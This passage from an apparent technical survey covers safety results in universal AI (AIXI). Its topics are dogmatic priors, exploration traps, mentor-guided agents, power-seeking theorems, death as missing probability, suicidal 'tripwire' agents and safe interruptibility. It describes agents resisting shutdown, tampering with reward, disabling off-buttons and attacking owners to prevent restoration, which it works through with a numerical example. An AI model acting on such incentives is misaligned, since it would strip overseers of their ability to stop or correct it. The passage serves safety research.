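While the agent goes left, $\nu$ and $\xi$ make identical predictions. Bayes' rule therefore leaves their relative weights at $\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}$ for $\nu$ and $\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$ for $\xi$, however long the history. Going left has at least the value that $\xi$ assigns to $\pi$, since both parts of the mixture agree about it. Going right has value 0 under $\nu$ and at most 1 under $\xi$, so altogether

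$$V^{*}_{\xi'}(h, \text{right}) \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon} \;<\; \varepsilon .$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the agent expects a reward of less than 0.01 from the right door. Once it has learnt that the left door gives 0.5, it will never try the right one, even if $\xi$ on its own assigns probability 1 to the right door giving 0.9. The agent might leave the policy only if it expected almost no reward from going left, since it would then have little to lose.

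The chosen policy $\pi$ can be bad. Suppose an agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and $\pi$ gets every third bit right. AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior then averages 1/3 per bit, while random guessing averages 1/2. Similarly, the prior can keep AIXI playing any slot machine that pays something on average.

Other Bayesian agents have the same weakness if their designers can choose the weights freely. Leike and Hutter name one notable exception, which requires that the agent's horizon grow without limit and that the agent can always get from any state of its environment to any other, so its mistakes are reversible.

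For an agent with a fixed lifetime of $m$ steps, Leike and Hutter also construct an indifference prior. Their machine reads the first $m$ bits of each program as a code that scrambles the agent's actions before they reach the environment. When averaged over all codes, the actions don't affect what the agent expects to see. Every policy is then optimal, so AIXI's actions depend only on how it breaks ties.

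### Every policy is Pareto optimal

In his 2012 survey, Hutter offered the guarantee that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Pareto optimality is defined without reference to the weights.

Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. Suppose a policy $\tilde\pi$ did at least as well as $\pi$ in every environment and better in at least one. The two policies must then choose different actions after some history $h'$. Consider an environment that reproduces the observations and rewards of $h'$, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent's next action is the one $\pi$ would take, and 0 forever otherwise. In this environment $\pi$ does better than $\tilde\pi$, which contradicts the assumption.

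The environment in the proof is always computable, even if $\pi$ is not, because its program needs to store only one finite history and one action. So a policy that walks straight through the right door is also Pareto optimal, since some environment in the class rewards exactly this. Moderately restricting the class does not change this result, because the environments in the proof need only finitely many states.

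### The intelligence score depends on the machine

Legg–Hutter intelligence does distinguish between policies, but Leike and Hutter show how far its ranking can change with the weights on environments. For any version of AIXI, there is an environment in which its first action leads to hell and every other first action leads to reward 1 for ever. If this environment gets 99.9 per cent of the weight and the rest is spread over all the others in the same proportions as before, that version of AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any policy that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999.

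The dogmatic prior has the reverse effect. For any computable policy, some universal prior brings its score as close as we like to the maximum, so even "do nothing" can be almost the most intelligent policy. AIXI keeps the top score only when the measure and the agent use the same machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence and that no optimality result for it is both nontrivial and objective.

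Genewein and colleagues nevertheless maintain that the universal prior is not arbitrary, since algorithmic information theory derives it from first principles. The theory does give a reason for weighting environments by $2^{-K}$, but the value of $K$ still depends on the machine.

### Would a natural machine or a long training history help?

One can reply that nobody would choose a universal machine that produces a dogmatic prior. Hutter asked only for "any reasonable $U$" and called AIXI essentially uniquely defined. The dogmatic prior is certainly contrived. It proves that universality alone guarantees nothing, but it is not evidence that a machine chosen for other reasons would produce a dogmatic prior.

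We can rely on this reply only if we know which machines are reasonable. Leike and Hutter describe Markus Müller's attempt to find a stable distribution over machines, starting from the probability that one universal machine simulates another, but no such distribution exists.

They also consider requiring that the chosen machine and a reference machine can each simulate the other with a short program. This excludes the indifference prior for a long-lived agent, because simulating the reference machine on the scrambling machine takes up to $m$ extra bits. Simulating the reference machine on the dogmatic machine takes at most $-\log_2 \varepsilon$ bits, rounded up, which is 7 bits for $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Simulating the dogmatic machine on the reference machine takes more bits the longer the shortest program for $\pi$ is, but the program for "always go left" is very short. The requirement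 therefore does little to exclude simple dogmas, and it doesn't settle which machine should be the reference.

Another reply is that data will correct a bad prior, but data does not correct the dogmatic prior, which is wrong only about actions AIXI never takes. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, mentions the standard response that different Solomonoff priors converge as more data comes in. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, rely on the result that a Bayesian agent's predictions converge to the truth if the true world is among its hypotheses. AIXI does learn to predict the consequences of the actions it takes, but these convergence results do not cover the actions it never takes. A billion steps through the left door do not change the weight of $\nu$, just as a billion ordinary rewards did not change the ratio of the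 camera model to the box model.

Training is more promising if people choose the agent's actions for a while. In the good world, a trainer could make the agent use the right-hand door once, and the first reward of 0.9 would refute $\nu$. Hutter expected much to depend on AIXI's early training, and he thought it would need a teacher at first just to avoid running out of battery. But Leike and Hutter's theorem covers every computable policy, including one that repeats the trainer's choices and then goes left forever. So for any finite training history, some universal prior remains dogmatic afterwards.

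If nobody has rigged the machine, training should still weaken such fears. A hypothesis in which the threat of punishment begins only after training has to encode the starting step. A typical step number around a million takes about 20 bits, so this hypothesis would have about a millionth of the weight of the original dogma, in which the threat applies from the start. However, there is one such hypothesis for every later starting step, so their weights add up.

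Using a natural machine together with varied training is therefore a reasonable answer to dogmas about harmless actions, but it does not help with a real trap. The choice of machine would determine $p$, but that value could be wrong, and a trainer who opens the right door in the trap world leaves the agent permanently trapped.

### Agents that explore enough to be optimal

Leike and Hutter attribute AIXI's dependence on its prior to a lack of exploration. An agent that discounts the future has to start collecting reward early, when it knows little, and the prior's biases then persist. They name extra exploration as a remedy. It makes a different kind of guarantee possible, called asymptotic optimality. In every computable environment $\nu$, with probability 1, the agent's value should approach the best value still available:

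$$V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) \;\to\; 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty .$$

This is the strong form. The weak form requires only that the average of the gap over all steps so far goes to zero.

AIXI has neither property, because it may stop exploring. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example in which one action always gives a reward of 0.5, and another gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the second action always giving 0, and uses a discount factor of 0.9. At the beginning, trying the second action once raises value from 0.5 to 0.5875. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that it will always give 0 rises to 102/103. Another try then has value at most about 0.455, so the agent never tries the action again, even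 if it starts giving a reward of 1 at step 1,000.

Other agents do reach asymptotic optimality. A Thompson-sampling agent picks an environment at random according to its current weights, acts for a while as if it were the true one, and then picks again. BayesExp, by Tor Lattimore, switches to pure exploration whenever its expected information gain exceeds a slowly falling threshold. Both are optimal in the weak sense. Leike and Hutter listed the strong form as impossible in 2015, but *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) presents Inq, an agent that achieves it if its horizon stays bounded. Inq is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn. The paper leaves open whether agents with an unbounded horizon can also achieve strong optimality.

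In the two-door example, this guarantee forces the agent into the trap. An agent that never opens the right door in the good world stays 0.4 below the optimum forever, so an asymptotically optimal agent must eventually open it. Its history up to that point is the same in the trap world, so it opens the right door there too. It then earns 0 forever but still satisfies the definition, because 0 is the best value available inside the trap.

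It does this even when it considers the trap very likely. If a Thompson-sampling agent gives the good world a weight of 1 per cent, it goes through the right door after about 100 picks on average. Leike and Hutter had already objected in 2015 that BayesExp must take exploratory actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

### Why such an agent tries everything

Cohen and colleagues extend the argument to general environments. Their main theorem assumes that the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments and that the true environment offers no "heaven", meaning that the agent's value does not keep coming arbitrarily close to 1. Under these assumptions, any event that we could recognise from the complete history will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible.

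An event remains accessible if the agent keeps returning to some recognisable kind of situation in which following a fixed computable plan for a fixed number of steps would cause the event with at least some fixed probability $\varepsilon > 0$. Otherwise the event has become inaccessible. Cohen and colleagues call an agent "incapacitated" if its own destruction has become inaccessible to it.

The proof starts from a lemma that such an agent must try everything infinitely often. Suppose the agent keeps getting opportunities to carry out some plan, but it does so only twice. Now imagine an environment that is identical to the true one until the plan has been carried out a third time, and that pays 1 for ever afterwards. This environment is computable and fits everything the agent ever sees. In it, the best policy would carry out the plan once more and reach a value of 1, while the agent's own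 value stays below 1 because there is no heaven in the true environment. The gap never closes, so the agent isn't asymptotically optimal after all. The same argument works for any finite number of tries. (For plans of several steps, the proof adds one step at a time.)

Now let the plan be one that causes the event with probability at least $\varepsilon$. After $n$ separate tries, the probability that the event has not happened is at most

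$$(1-\varepsilon)^n ,$$

which goes to zero. With a risk of 1 per cent per try, about 37 per cent of agents would survive 100 tries, and about 1 in 23,000 would survive 1,000. For weakly optimal agents the conclusion is slightly weaker. The event either happens or stops being accessible from situations that take up a lasting share of the agent's time.

One of the three researchers had met the problem as a child, when he wondered whether jumping from a great enough height would let him fly. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out. He thought it unlikely that he would fly and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out.

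The no-heaven assumption excludes the important case of an agent that could secure a reward of 1 for ever by tampering. Such an agent could reach a heaven, so the general theorem would not apply to it. According to Cohen and colleagues, this makes no difference for Thompson sampling, BayesExp or Inq, which try everything anyway. Since the result covers any recognisable event, these agents would also end up tampering with their reward or harming someone, unless that became inaccessible first.

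"Incapacitated" is a loaded word for the alternative to destruction, because it also covers an agent that has become indestructible, and a chess program loses nothing by being unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues reply that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of ability to have no means of self-destruction, since even a pen can be one. The theorem also sets no time limit, so an agent might work safely for centuries before it tries the wrong experiment. It does rule out a guarantee that the agent will both learn to do as well as possible in every computable world and avoid every accessible danger.

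Much of reinforcement learning avoids the issue by assuming that environments are ergodic, meaning that the agent can get from every state to every other and so can recover from any mistake. Cohen and colleagues argue that results based on this assumption may be misleading about real dangers, because it rules out irreversible damage. They find it reasonable that AIXI may at some point decide that more exploration isn't worth the risk. But AIXI's weights determine when it stops exploring, which may be too early or too late.

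### Letting a mentor explore

Cohen and colleagues propose Mentee, an agent with the more modest aim of doing at least as well as a mentor. Mentee leaves all deliberate exploration to the mentor. At each step it hands control to the mentor with some probability $\beta$, and otherwise it maximises expected reward as AIXI does. The mentor does not have to be good at the task, but we have to trust it not to explore recklessly.

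The probability of handing over depends on how much Mentee expects to learn:

$$\beta(h_{<t}) = \sum_{m \ge 1}\;\sum_{k=0}^{\min\{m-1,\,t\}} \frac{1}{m^2(m+1)}\, \min\!\Big\{1,\; \frac{\eta}{m}\, V^{\mathrm{IG}}_{m,k}(h_{<t})\Big\} .$$

Here $V^{\mathrm{IG}}_{m,k}$ is the information that Mentee expected, $k$ steps ago, to gain from $m$ steps under the mentor's control, measured by how far its beliefs about the environment and the mentor's policy would move. The constant $\eta$ sets how readily Mentee seeks information. The sum over $m$ covers periods of mentor control of every length. The formula also counts recent values, which keeps up Mentee's chance of completing a long period once it has started one.

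Two theorems hold with probability 1 if Mentee's horizon is bounded and its hypotheses include the true environment and the mentor's true policy. The first is that $\beta$ goes to zero, so Mentee asks for help less and less. The second is that Mentee's long-run value is at least as high as the mentor's would be from the same position. The first holds because Mentee's prior contains finite uncertainty, so there is only a finite amount to learn. As this runs out, Mentee's estimates of the reward that it and the mentor would get become accurate. If Mentee were doing worse than the mentor, these estimates would show it, and Mentee would change its policy.

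Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee in a $10 \times 10$ grid with walls, reward dispensers and traps. A dispenser gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75 on each visit, and a trap gave a reward of −30 for ever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee received more reward on average than Thompson sampling, BayesExp, Inq and the mentor itself, and it handed control to the mentor in about 7 per cent of steps. The other three learners explored until they fell into a trap.

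This test is favourable because Mentee knew from the start that any cell might contain a trap, and considered a trap as likely as an empty cell, a wall or a dispenser. A one-in-four chance of a permanent −30 gives even an agent that only maximises expected reward a reason to avoid unknown cells.

In the two-door example, having a mentor might not be enough to keep Mentee out of the trap. Suppose the mentor always goes left because it knows about the trap. Mentee learns that the mentor goes left and that the left door gives a reward of 0.5. It does not infer that the right door is dangerous, because it keeps its beliefs about the mentor separate from its beliefs about the environment. If its prior gives the good world a weight of 0.6, Mentee walks through the right door the first time it acts for itself.

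Both theorems still hold after this mistake, since the mentor could earn nothing inside the trap either. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that only Mentee's exploration is safe and that it may still be destroyed by generalising badly while pursuing reward. They mention Kosoy's agent, which takes an action in a given state only after seeing the mentor do so, and so would avoid the right-hand door. That approach requires a world with finitely many fully visible states, whereas in a general environment the agent may never be in the same situation twice. Later designs that defer to a mentor also make the agent pessimistic when it acts for itself.

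## Power, death and shutdown

A reward maximiser has a reason to keep people away from its off switch if it expects less reward once it is off. Whether it expects less depends on the reward function, which the designers choose. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) therefore studies possible reward functions in general. It proves that in many environments most of them make it optimal to stay switched on and keep options open, even though they don't reward survival itself.

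### Counting reward functions

The theorem concerns finite Markov decision processes, which have finitely many states and actions. The agent sees which state it is in, and the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action. A reward function $R$ gives every state a number. This setting is much narrower than AIXI's, where what happens next can depend on the entire history. Turner and colleagues model a highly intelligent agent as following an optimal policy. They hold the environment fixed and vary $R$.

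They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. To measure the power of a state $s$, they draw reward functions at random from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ and average the value that an optimal agent could get from $s$:

$$\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\, V^{*}_{R}(s,\gamma) - R(s) \,\big] .$$

$V^{*}_{R}$ is the plain discounted sum of rewards, starting with the reward for $s$. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent is already in $s$ and can't change that. The fraction in front puts the result on the scale of a single reward. One action seeks more power than another if it leads, on average, to states with more power.

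In a simple example, an agent can go left or right. On the left is one end state, "off", which it can never leave. On the right is a junction that leads to three other end states, A, B and C. The reward of each state is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The off state has power 1/2, the average of one such number. The junction has power 3/4, the average of the highest of three, so going right is the more power-seeking choice.

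Going right is also usually optimal. An agent that maximises only its long-run average reward heads for whichever end state has the highest reward. The rewards of the four end states are independent and identically distributed, so each state is equally likely to be the best. Three of the four are on the right, so going right is optimal three times in four. An agent that maximises only the next reward has no such tendency, because it compares the off state with the junction, and each is equally likely to have the higher reward.

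Turner and colleagues' main result relies on symmetry and doesn't need random rewards. Any four different numbers can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways, only six of which put the highest number on "off". Each assignment is a reward function, and the set of all 24 is its *orbit*. If a reward function makes left better, swapping the rewards of "off" and A gives one that makes right better. This pairs every reward function that makes left better with a different one that makes right better, so left can never be better for a majority of an orbit.

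The general theorem works the same way. It applies when the long-run possibilities after one choice contain a copy of those after the other, and it guarantees that at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. The guarantee for all discount factors needs a stricter symmetry, while the version for long-run average reward applies much more widely. That version covers shutdown, because a terminal state allows only one long-run outcome and a working agent usually has many. In the video game Pac-Man, a player who walks into a ghost ends in one "game over" state, while a player who stays alive can reach thousands of different long-run situations. If rewards are independent and identically distributed, a single end state among 1,000 has a one in a thousand chance of being the best.

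However, optimal agents don't necessarily seek power. Turner and colleagues give an example in which going north leads to three end states, and going north-east leads to two of the same three by a shorter route. Going north gives the agent more power (3/4 against 2/3). But if the agent is patient but not completely indifferent to delay, north-east is optimal two times in three, because north is the longer route to two of the end states. Their concept of power also covers harmless behaviour. For example, an optimal agent moving through a room will tend not to break a vase right away, because breaking it removes options. Turner and colleagues say they don't yet formally understand when seeking this kind of power takes power away from others.

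### From typical rewards to actual goals

The count gives every rearrangement of a reward function the same weight, but designers do not choose rewards that way. A reward of 1 for being off and 0 for everything else makes shutdown optimal and is easy to write down, even though it is only one rearrangement among many. It would produce a useless machine. A more useful function would give reward for work until somebody orders the agent to stop, and for being off afterwards. This is possible if the state records whether the order has been given. The share of random reward functions with this form is weak evidence of how often a competent designer would find one.

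Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to specify one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. They also write that agents maximising average reward would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible. This follows from their theorem only if the reward is chosen without regard to shutdown and the environment has the right symmetry. The theorem also covers only optimal policies, and training may produce a policy that is far from optimal. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to generalise to learned policies and partly hidden environments, but caution that they have not proved that superintelligent agents will seek power.

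They note that assuming optimality can overstate an agent's power. Some policy would pick the winning lottery ticket, but we wouldn't normally say that you have the power to win the lottery. They therefore also define power using the best policy the agent knows how to find, instead of the optimal one. By this measure, an agent may have more power in a place with few options it understands than in one with many it would never discover.

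The result also depends on attaching rewards to states. AIXI's model has only histories, not states, and *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI to agents that assign a utility to each possible history as a whole. We can see how this affects the counting argument by giving the agent in the example a second move with three possible actions. On the right, these actions lead to A, B and C. On the left, the agent is off and none of the three has any effect.

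| What the agent's utility depends on | Outcomes on the left | Outcomes on the right | Chance that right is optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The end state | 1 | 3 | 3/4 |
| The whole history of actions and observations | 3 | 3 | 1/2 |
| The observations only | 1 | 3 | 3/4 |

The chances again assume independent and identically distributed utilities. In the second row, the tendency to avoid shutdown disappears, because the agent may care about which ineffective action it takes while it is off. Most utility functions over whole histories are strange in this way, treating two histories as completely different even if the world looks the same in both. If being off means that the agent takes no more actions, the left side has one history again and the tendency returns. It then grows with time, since ten further moves on the right would give 59,049 histories for every one on the left.

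Power-seeking is therefore typical of goals about how the world turns out, and designers of useful agents will mostly want to give them such goals. Not every goal that a history-based agent could have leads to power-seeking. AIXI's goal is fixed as the sum of its rewards, so what matters is how much reward it expects once it is off.

### Death as missing probability

Some probability is missing from AIXI's predictions, because no general method can identify the programs that stop producing output and leave them out of the prior. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, take the missing part literally. A policy chooses an action after a history that ends with an observation and a reward. If these never arrive, the agent never acts again, and Martin and colleagues call this death. The probability of death after history $h_{<t}$ and action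 $a_t$ is then

$$L_{\nu}(h_{<t}\, a_t) = 1 - \sum_{o_t r_t} \nu(o_t r_t \mid h_{<t}\, a_t) .$$

One could also model death as a state in which the agent receives the same observation and the same reward for ever. Martin and colleagues prove that, for an agent that maximises value, the two models are equivalent if the reward in the death state is 0, because futures that don't exist and futures with only zero rewards both add nothing to the expected sum of rewards. The agent therefore behaves as if it had assigned a value to dying, although nobody gave it one and it may have no explicit idea of death.

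Death's implicit reward stays at zero when the designers change the other rewards. For example, an informed agent, which already knows the true environment, might have a value of 0.6 if it carries on, and also have an action that kills it at once. The designers then subtract 1 from every reward it can get while alive, so that these rewards lie in $[-1,0]$ instead of $[0,1]$.

| Rewards | Living on | Dying, as missing probability | Dying, as a state whose reward is also shifted |
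|---|---|---|---|
| In $[0,1]$ | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| In $[-1,0]$ | −0.4 | 0 | −1 |

In ordinary reinforcement learning, subtracting a constant from every reward does not change which policy is best, as the last column shows. With missing probability, the same change turns an agent that avoids death into one that seeks it. Martin and colleagues prove this for the informed agent. If rewards are never negative and some action has a value above 0, the agent avoids any action that means certain death. If all rewards are negative, the agent chooses certain death whenever it can.

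Lowering every reward by a constant can also make an agent reckless before it makes it suicidal. Wyeth and Hutter describe an environment with a safe action that gives a reward of 1 and a perilous action that has a one-half chance of ending the interaction and otherwise gives a reward of 2. The reward at step $t$ has weight $2^{-t}$, so always playing safe has an expected value of 1 and always taking the perilous action has an expected value of 2/3. If we subtract 0.6 from both rewards, these values become 0.4 and about 0.47. Both rewards are still positive, so the agent still prefers life to certain death, but it now accepts an even chance of dying at every step.

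### AIXI's growing belief in its own survival

AIXI has to learn how dangerous its environment is, but it can never learn this from its own death. Martin and colleagues compare the true environment, which carries some risk of death, with a safe version that gives the same observations and rewards in the same proportions, but with their probabilities scaled up to add to one. Every time AIXI survives a step that could have killed it, Bayes' rule shifts weight from the true environment to the safe one, and only death could shift it back.

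For example, suppose the real risk is 1 per cent per step and the agent considers only these two environments, with equal initial weights. After 100 steps, the weight of the risky environment has fallen to 27 per cent, so the agent estimates its risk at 0.27 per cent per step. After 1,000 steps, which very few agents survive, its estimate is below one in two million, although the real risk is still 1 per cent.

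Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimated probability of death, along the course of action it actually takes, goes to zero in the limit whether or not the environment is safe. The longer AIXI survives in a dangerous environment, the more confident it therefore becomes that its current course is safe. It doesn't necessarily conclude that it is immortal. If it always stays away from a cliff, its experience fits an environment where jumping is deadly and one where jumping is harmless equally well, so it may still believe that jumping would kill it. The same bias could make AIXI less concerned about being switched off. After running for years under a real risk of shutdown, it would expect almost no such risk as long as it went on as before, so it would see little to gain from defending itself.

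All of this assumes that missing probability represents death. Wyeth and Hutter doubt it, and Hutter is a co-author of both papers. They know of no strong argument that the two tend to coincide, and they find it as natural to treat the missing probability as ignorance. A program may stop producing output because it is a defective predictor, and a program that does describe a power cut may just as well keep predicting zero rewards forever. If the missing probability isn't death, an agent with negative rewards seeks situations where its models stop making predictions, which may not be situations where it has been switched off. Rescaling AIXI's predictions at each step so that they add to one would also remove the missing probability, and adding the same amount to every reward would then have no effect.

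### Making a powerful agent stop itself

Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using the suicidal agent's incentives as a tripwire. With rewards in $[-1,0]$, an agent too weak to destroy itself works for the least negative reward it can get. Once it can end its own existence, it has a reason to do so instead of making itself still more intelligent. An ordinary tripwire requires designers to list in advance the actions that trigger a shutdown, and a sufficiently intelligent agent may find a way around the list. This proposal doesn't need one. Martin and colleagues accept that a suicidal agent is itself dangerous and that giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself is a significant design problem.

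The proposal has an attractive feature in light of the earlier arguments about reward tampering. If all rewards are at most 0, the best an agent could achieve by tampering is a reward of 0 for ever, which is worth exactly as much as being dead. The agent would also have to defend a tampered reward against anyone who might repair it, while death, if final, would require no defence.

That proviso is the weak point. In the online discussion *Has anyone reviewed Marcus Hutter’s ASI Safety via suicide?*, a commenter who says they are not an AI safety researcher objects that people build an agent to do something. The commenter argues that an agent that wants to end itself can work this out, so it may first overpower the people who could force it to keep existing.

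We can put numbers on this objection with the agent whose life is worth −0.4. Assume that after it destroys itself there is an even chance that its owners restore it from a backup, history included, and take away its means of self-destruction. Destroying itself now is then worth $0.5 \times (-0.4) = -0.2$. Alternatively, it could spend $k$ steps making sure that nobody can restore it, at its usual −0.4 per step, and then die for good. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this is worth

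$$-0.4\,\big(1 - 0.99^{k}\big),$$

which is better than −0.2 for any $k$ up to 68. If the chance of a restart is only 5 per cent, the agent will spend at most five steps. The incentive to attack therefore depends on whether the owners can convince the agent that they will leave it off, and they have an obvious motive not to.

The objection is weaker if the owners restart the system with an empty memory, because in the formal model this begins a new history, and the old agent's value does not include the new agent's rewards. But the restarted machine has the same preference for death, so the owners run the same risk each time they restart it.

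An agent that is still too weak to destroy itself may be able to make people do it. If people shut down agents that cause damage, an agent with negative rewards has a reason to cause damage. The theorems about the informed agent don't cover this case, because they only apply to an action that causes certain and immediate death. The commenter also asks whether anyone could build systems with this kind of reward range that compete with the best commercial models, and points out that a safe but limited agent doesn't stop other people from building a dangerous one.

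The evidence supports only the claim that the level of the rewards can reverse a formal agent's preference between life and death, if the agent treats death as worth 0. An agent that prefers death may still do harm in bringing it about. A design that relies on this preference would need to give the agent an easy, harmless way to end itself before it is strong enough to use a harmful one, and a reliable promise that nobody will bring it back.

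### Agents that do not learn to resist interruption

Another approach is to try to make an agent indifferent to being switched off, rather than make it want to be off. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies a scenario in which a person repeatedly presses a red button to stop a learning agent or take it out of a bad situation. It assumes that the reward function is already correct for the task. Yudkowsky, in *Interruptibility*, classes the problem as part of corrigibility and says that an agent that people interrupt must not learn to avoid future interruptions.

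Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a robot that can sort boxes in a warehouse or get more reward by fetching boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in. The robot gets no reward for those trips, so it may learn to stay inside. The people only meant to protect the robot from the rain, but they have changed the task it is learning. An agent could learn to disable its shutdown button in the same way.

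Their first step is to treat the interruption as a temporary change of policy instead of an event in the environment. While people interrupt the agent, it follows an *interruption policy* $\pi^{\mathrm{INT}}$, such as "stop all motion". At other times it follows its own base policy $\pi$. The combined policy is

$$\mathrm{INT}^{\theta}(\pi)(a \mid h_{<t}) = \theta_t\, I(h_{<t})\, \pi^{\mathrm{INT}}(a \mid h_{<t}) + \big(1 - \theta_t\, I(h_{<t})\big)\, \pi(a \mid h_{<t}) .$$

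$I(h_{<t})$ indicates whether the agent should be interrupted given the history, for instance because somebody has pressed the button. The agent then obeys with probability $\theta_t$. This probability has to rise towards 1, but it may start lower, because an agent that people always stop in the same place may never learn what lies beyond that place.

A base policy $\pi$ is *safely interruptible* if, for every choice of $I$ and $\pi^{\mathrm{INT}}$, there is some such sequence $\theta_t$ for which

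$$V^{*}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) \;\to\; 0$$

with probability 1 in every environment $\mu$ of the class. The combined policy produces the history $h_{<t}$, so it contains all the interruptions so far. Both values then assume that no interruption will ever happen again. The agent must therefore learn to do the original task as well as possible, as if each interruption were the last. Like asymptotic optimality, this property has a strong form, given here, and a weak one.

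### Which learners qualify

Orseau and Armstrong give a small example of what can go wrong. In state 1, the agent can stay for a reward of 0.9 or move to state 2 for a reward of 1. In state 2, it gets another 1 for moving back, but people may interrupt it there and force it to take an action that gives a reward of 0. The discount factor is 0.5. Without interruptions, moving back and forth has value 1 and staying in state 1 has value 0.9. If people interrupt at least half the time in state 2, moving back and forth has value at most 0.875. A policy that takes account of the interruptions therefore stays in state 1, where nobody interrupts it. This policy collects the most reward when people can interrupt the agent, but it isn't safely interruptible.

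Whether a learning algorithm ends up with that policy depends on how it updates its estimates. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that keep a table $Q(s,a)$ of how much reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step, they move the entry towards a target:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'), \qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s', a_{\text{next}}) .$$

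Here $s'$ is the new state and $a_{\text{next}}$ is the action the agent actually takes there. When people force the agent to take the bad action in state 2, Sarsa includes that action's low value in its estimate for going to state 2. Q-learning uses the value of the best action available in state 2, so the forced action doesn't lower its estimate.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible in the strong sense and that Sarsa isn't, even in the weak sense. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its update uses a next action drawn from its own base policy instead of the forced one. These results hold in finite Markov decision processes where every state is reachable from every other and the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often despite the interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether all algorithms that search among policies could easily be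 made safely interruptible. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) adds policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly to increase reward, to the algorithms that aren't safely interruptible without modification.

Orseau and Armstrong also wanted to address the worry that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown because shutdown lowers its expected reward. AIXI is a poor candidate for their definition of safe interruptibility, since it isn't even weakly asymptotically optimal. They instead use an agent by Lattimore and Hutter that learns to act optimally in every deterministic computable environment. It goes through a fixed list of environments, adopts the first that fits its history and follows the best policy for it. It occasionally explores by taking random actions for about $\log t$ steps. Orseau and Armstrong prove that a version of this agent that explores slightly more often is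 safely interruptible in the weak sense.

The proof uses $\theta_t = 1 - 1/\log(t+1)$. With natural logarithms, the agent obeys the button about 86 per cent of the time after a thousand steps, 93 per cent after a million and 95 per cent after a billion. With the original, rarer exploration, $\theta_t$ would have to rise more slowly, reaching only about 67 per cent after a billion steps. The agent chooses at random whether to obey, independently at each step, so somebody who keeps pressing the button will usually succeed soon, but a single ignored press could be disastrous if the agent is at the edge of a cliff. The ever longer bursts of random exploration also expose the agent to the traps that threaten asymptotically optimal agents in general.

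### What indifference does not provide

This agent is a counterexample to the claim that every highly capable learner must resist interruption, though it learns to act in the way that would be optimal if it were never interrupted again. An agent that correctly predicts interruptions and plans for the most reward may still avoid them, and AIXI plans this way if its models include the button. Designers can therefore build a capable learner without the incentive to resist, but they have to choose it deliberately.

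Indifference to interruption also gives the agent no reason to protect the button. A safely interruptible agent will take the button apart for its copper wire if doing so earns slightly more reward, because it expects never to be interrupted again and so loses nothing. The model also treats $\theta_t$ and $\pi^{\mathrm{INT}}$ as parts of the agent and gives the agent no action that rewrites them, though a real machine might have one.

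*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* uses "interruptibility" more broadly than Orseau and Armstrong do. Operators must be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and the agent must be unable to tamper with the controls they use. The document recommends building these controls outside the agent's reasoning loop, with system-level privileges. Such controls would be useful even if the agent had a motive to resist, whereas Orseau and Armstrong's definition concerns only whether learning creates that motive.

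Orseau and Armstrong's approach doesn't suit interruptions that the agent should prepare for. If people switch a robot off at two o'clock every night, they want it to put down whatever it is carrying first. A robot that plans as if it will never be interrupted has no reason to do this. Orseau and Armstrong think scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution, since the agent would have to take the coming shutdown into account without trying to prevent it.

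## General agents that do not maximise a reward signal

One response to reward tampering is to give a general agent a goal other than reward. An agent that isn't trying to maximise reward has no reason to take control of whatever supplies it. AIXI's prior and planning method don't depend on reward, so we can keep both and change only what the agent maximises. How much safer this makes the agent depends on what the new goal refers to and on what the agent does when it can rewrite that goal.

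### The dispute over "reward is enough"

In *Reward Is Enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton propose that we can understand intelligence and all its abilities as serving the maximisation of reward. One of their examples is an agent that gets a reward of 1 for every round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it may have to understand tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help and perhaps found a company. A simple reward could therefore produce general intelligence in a complex enough world.

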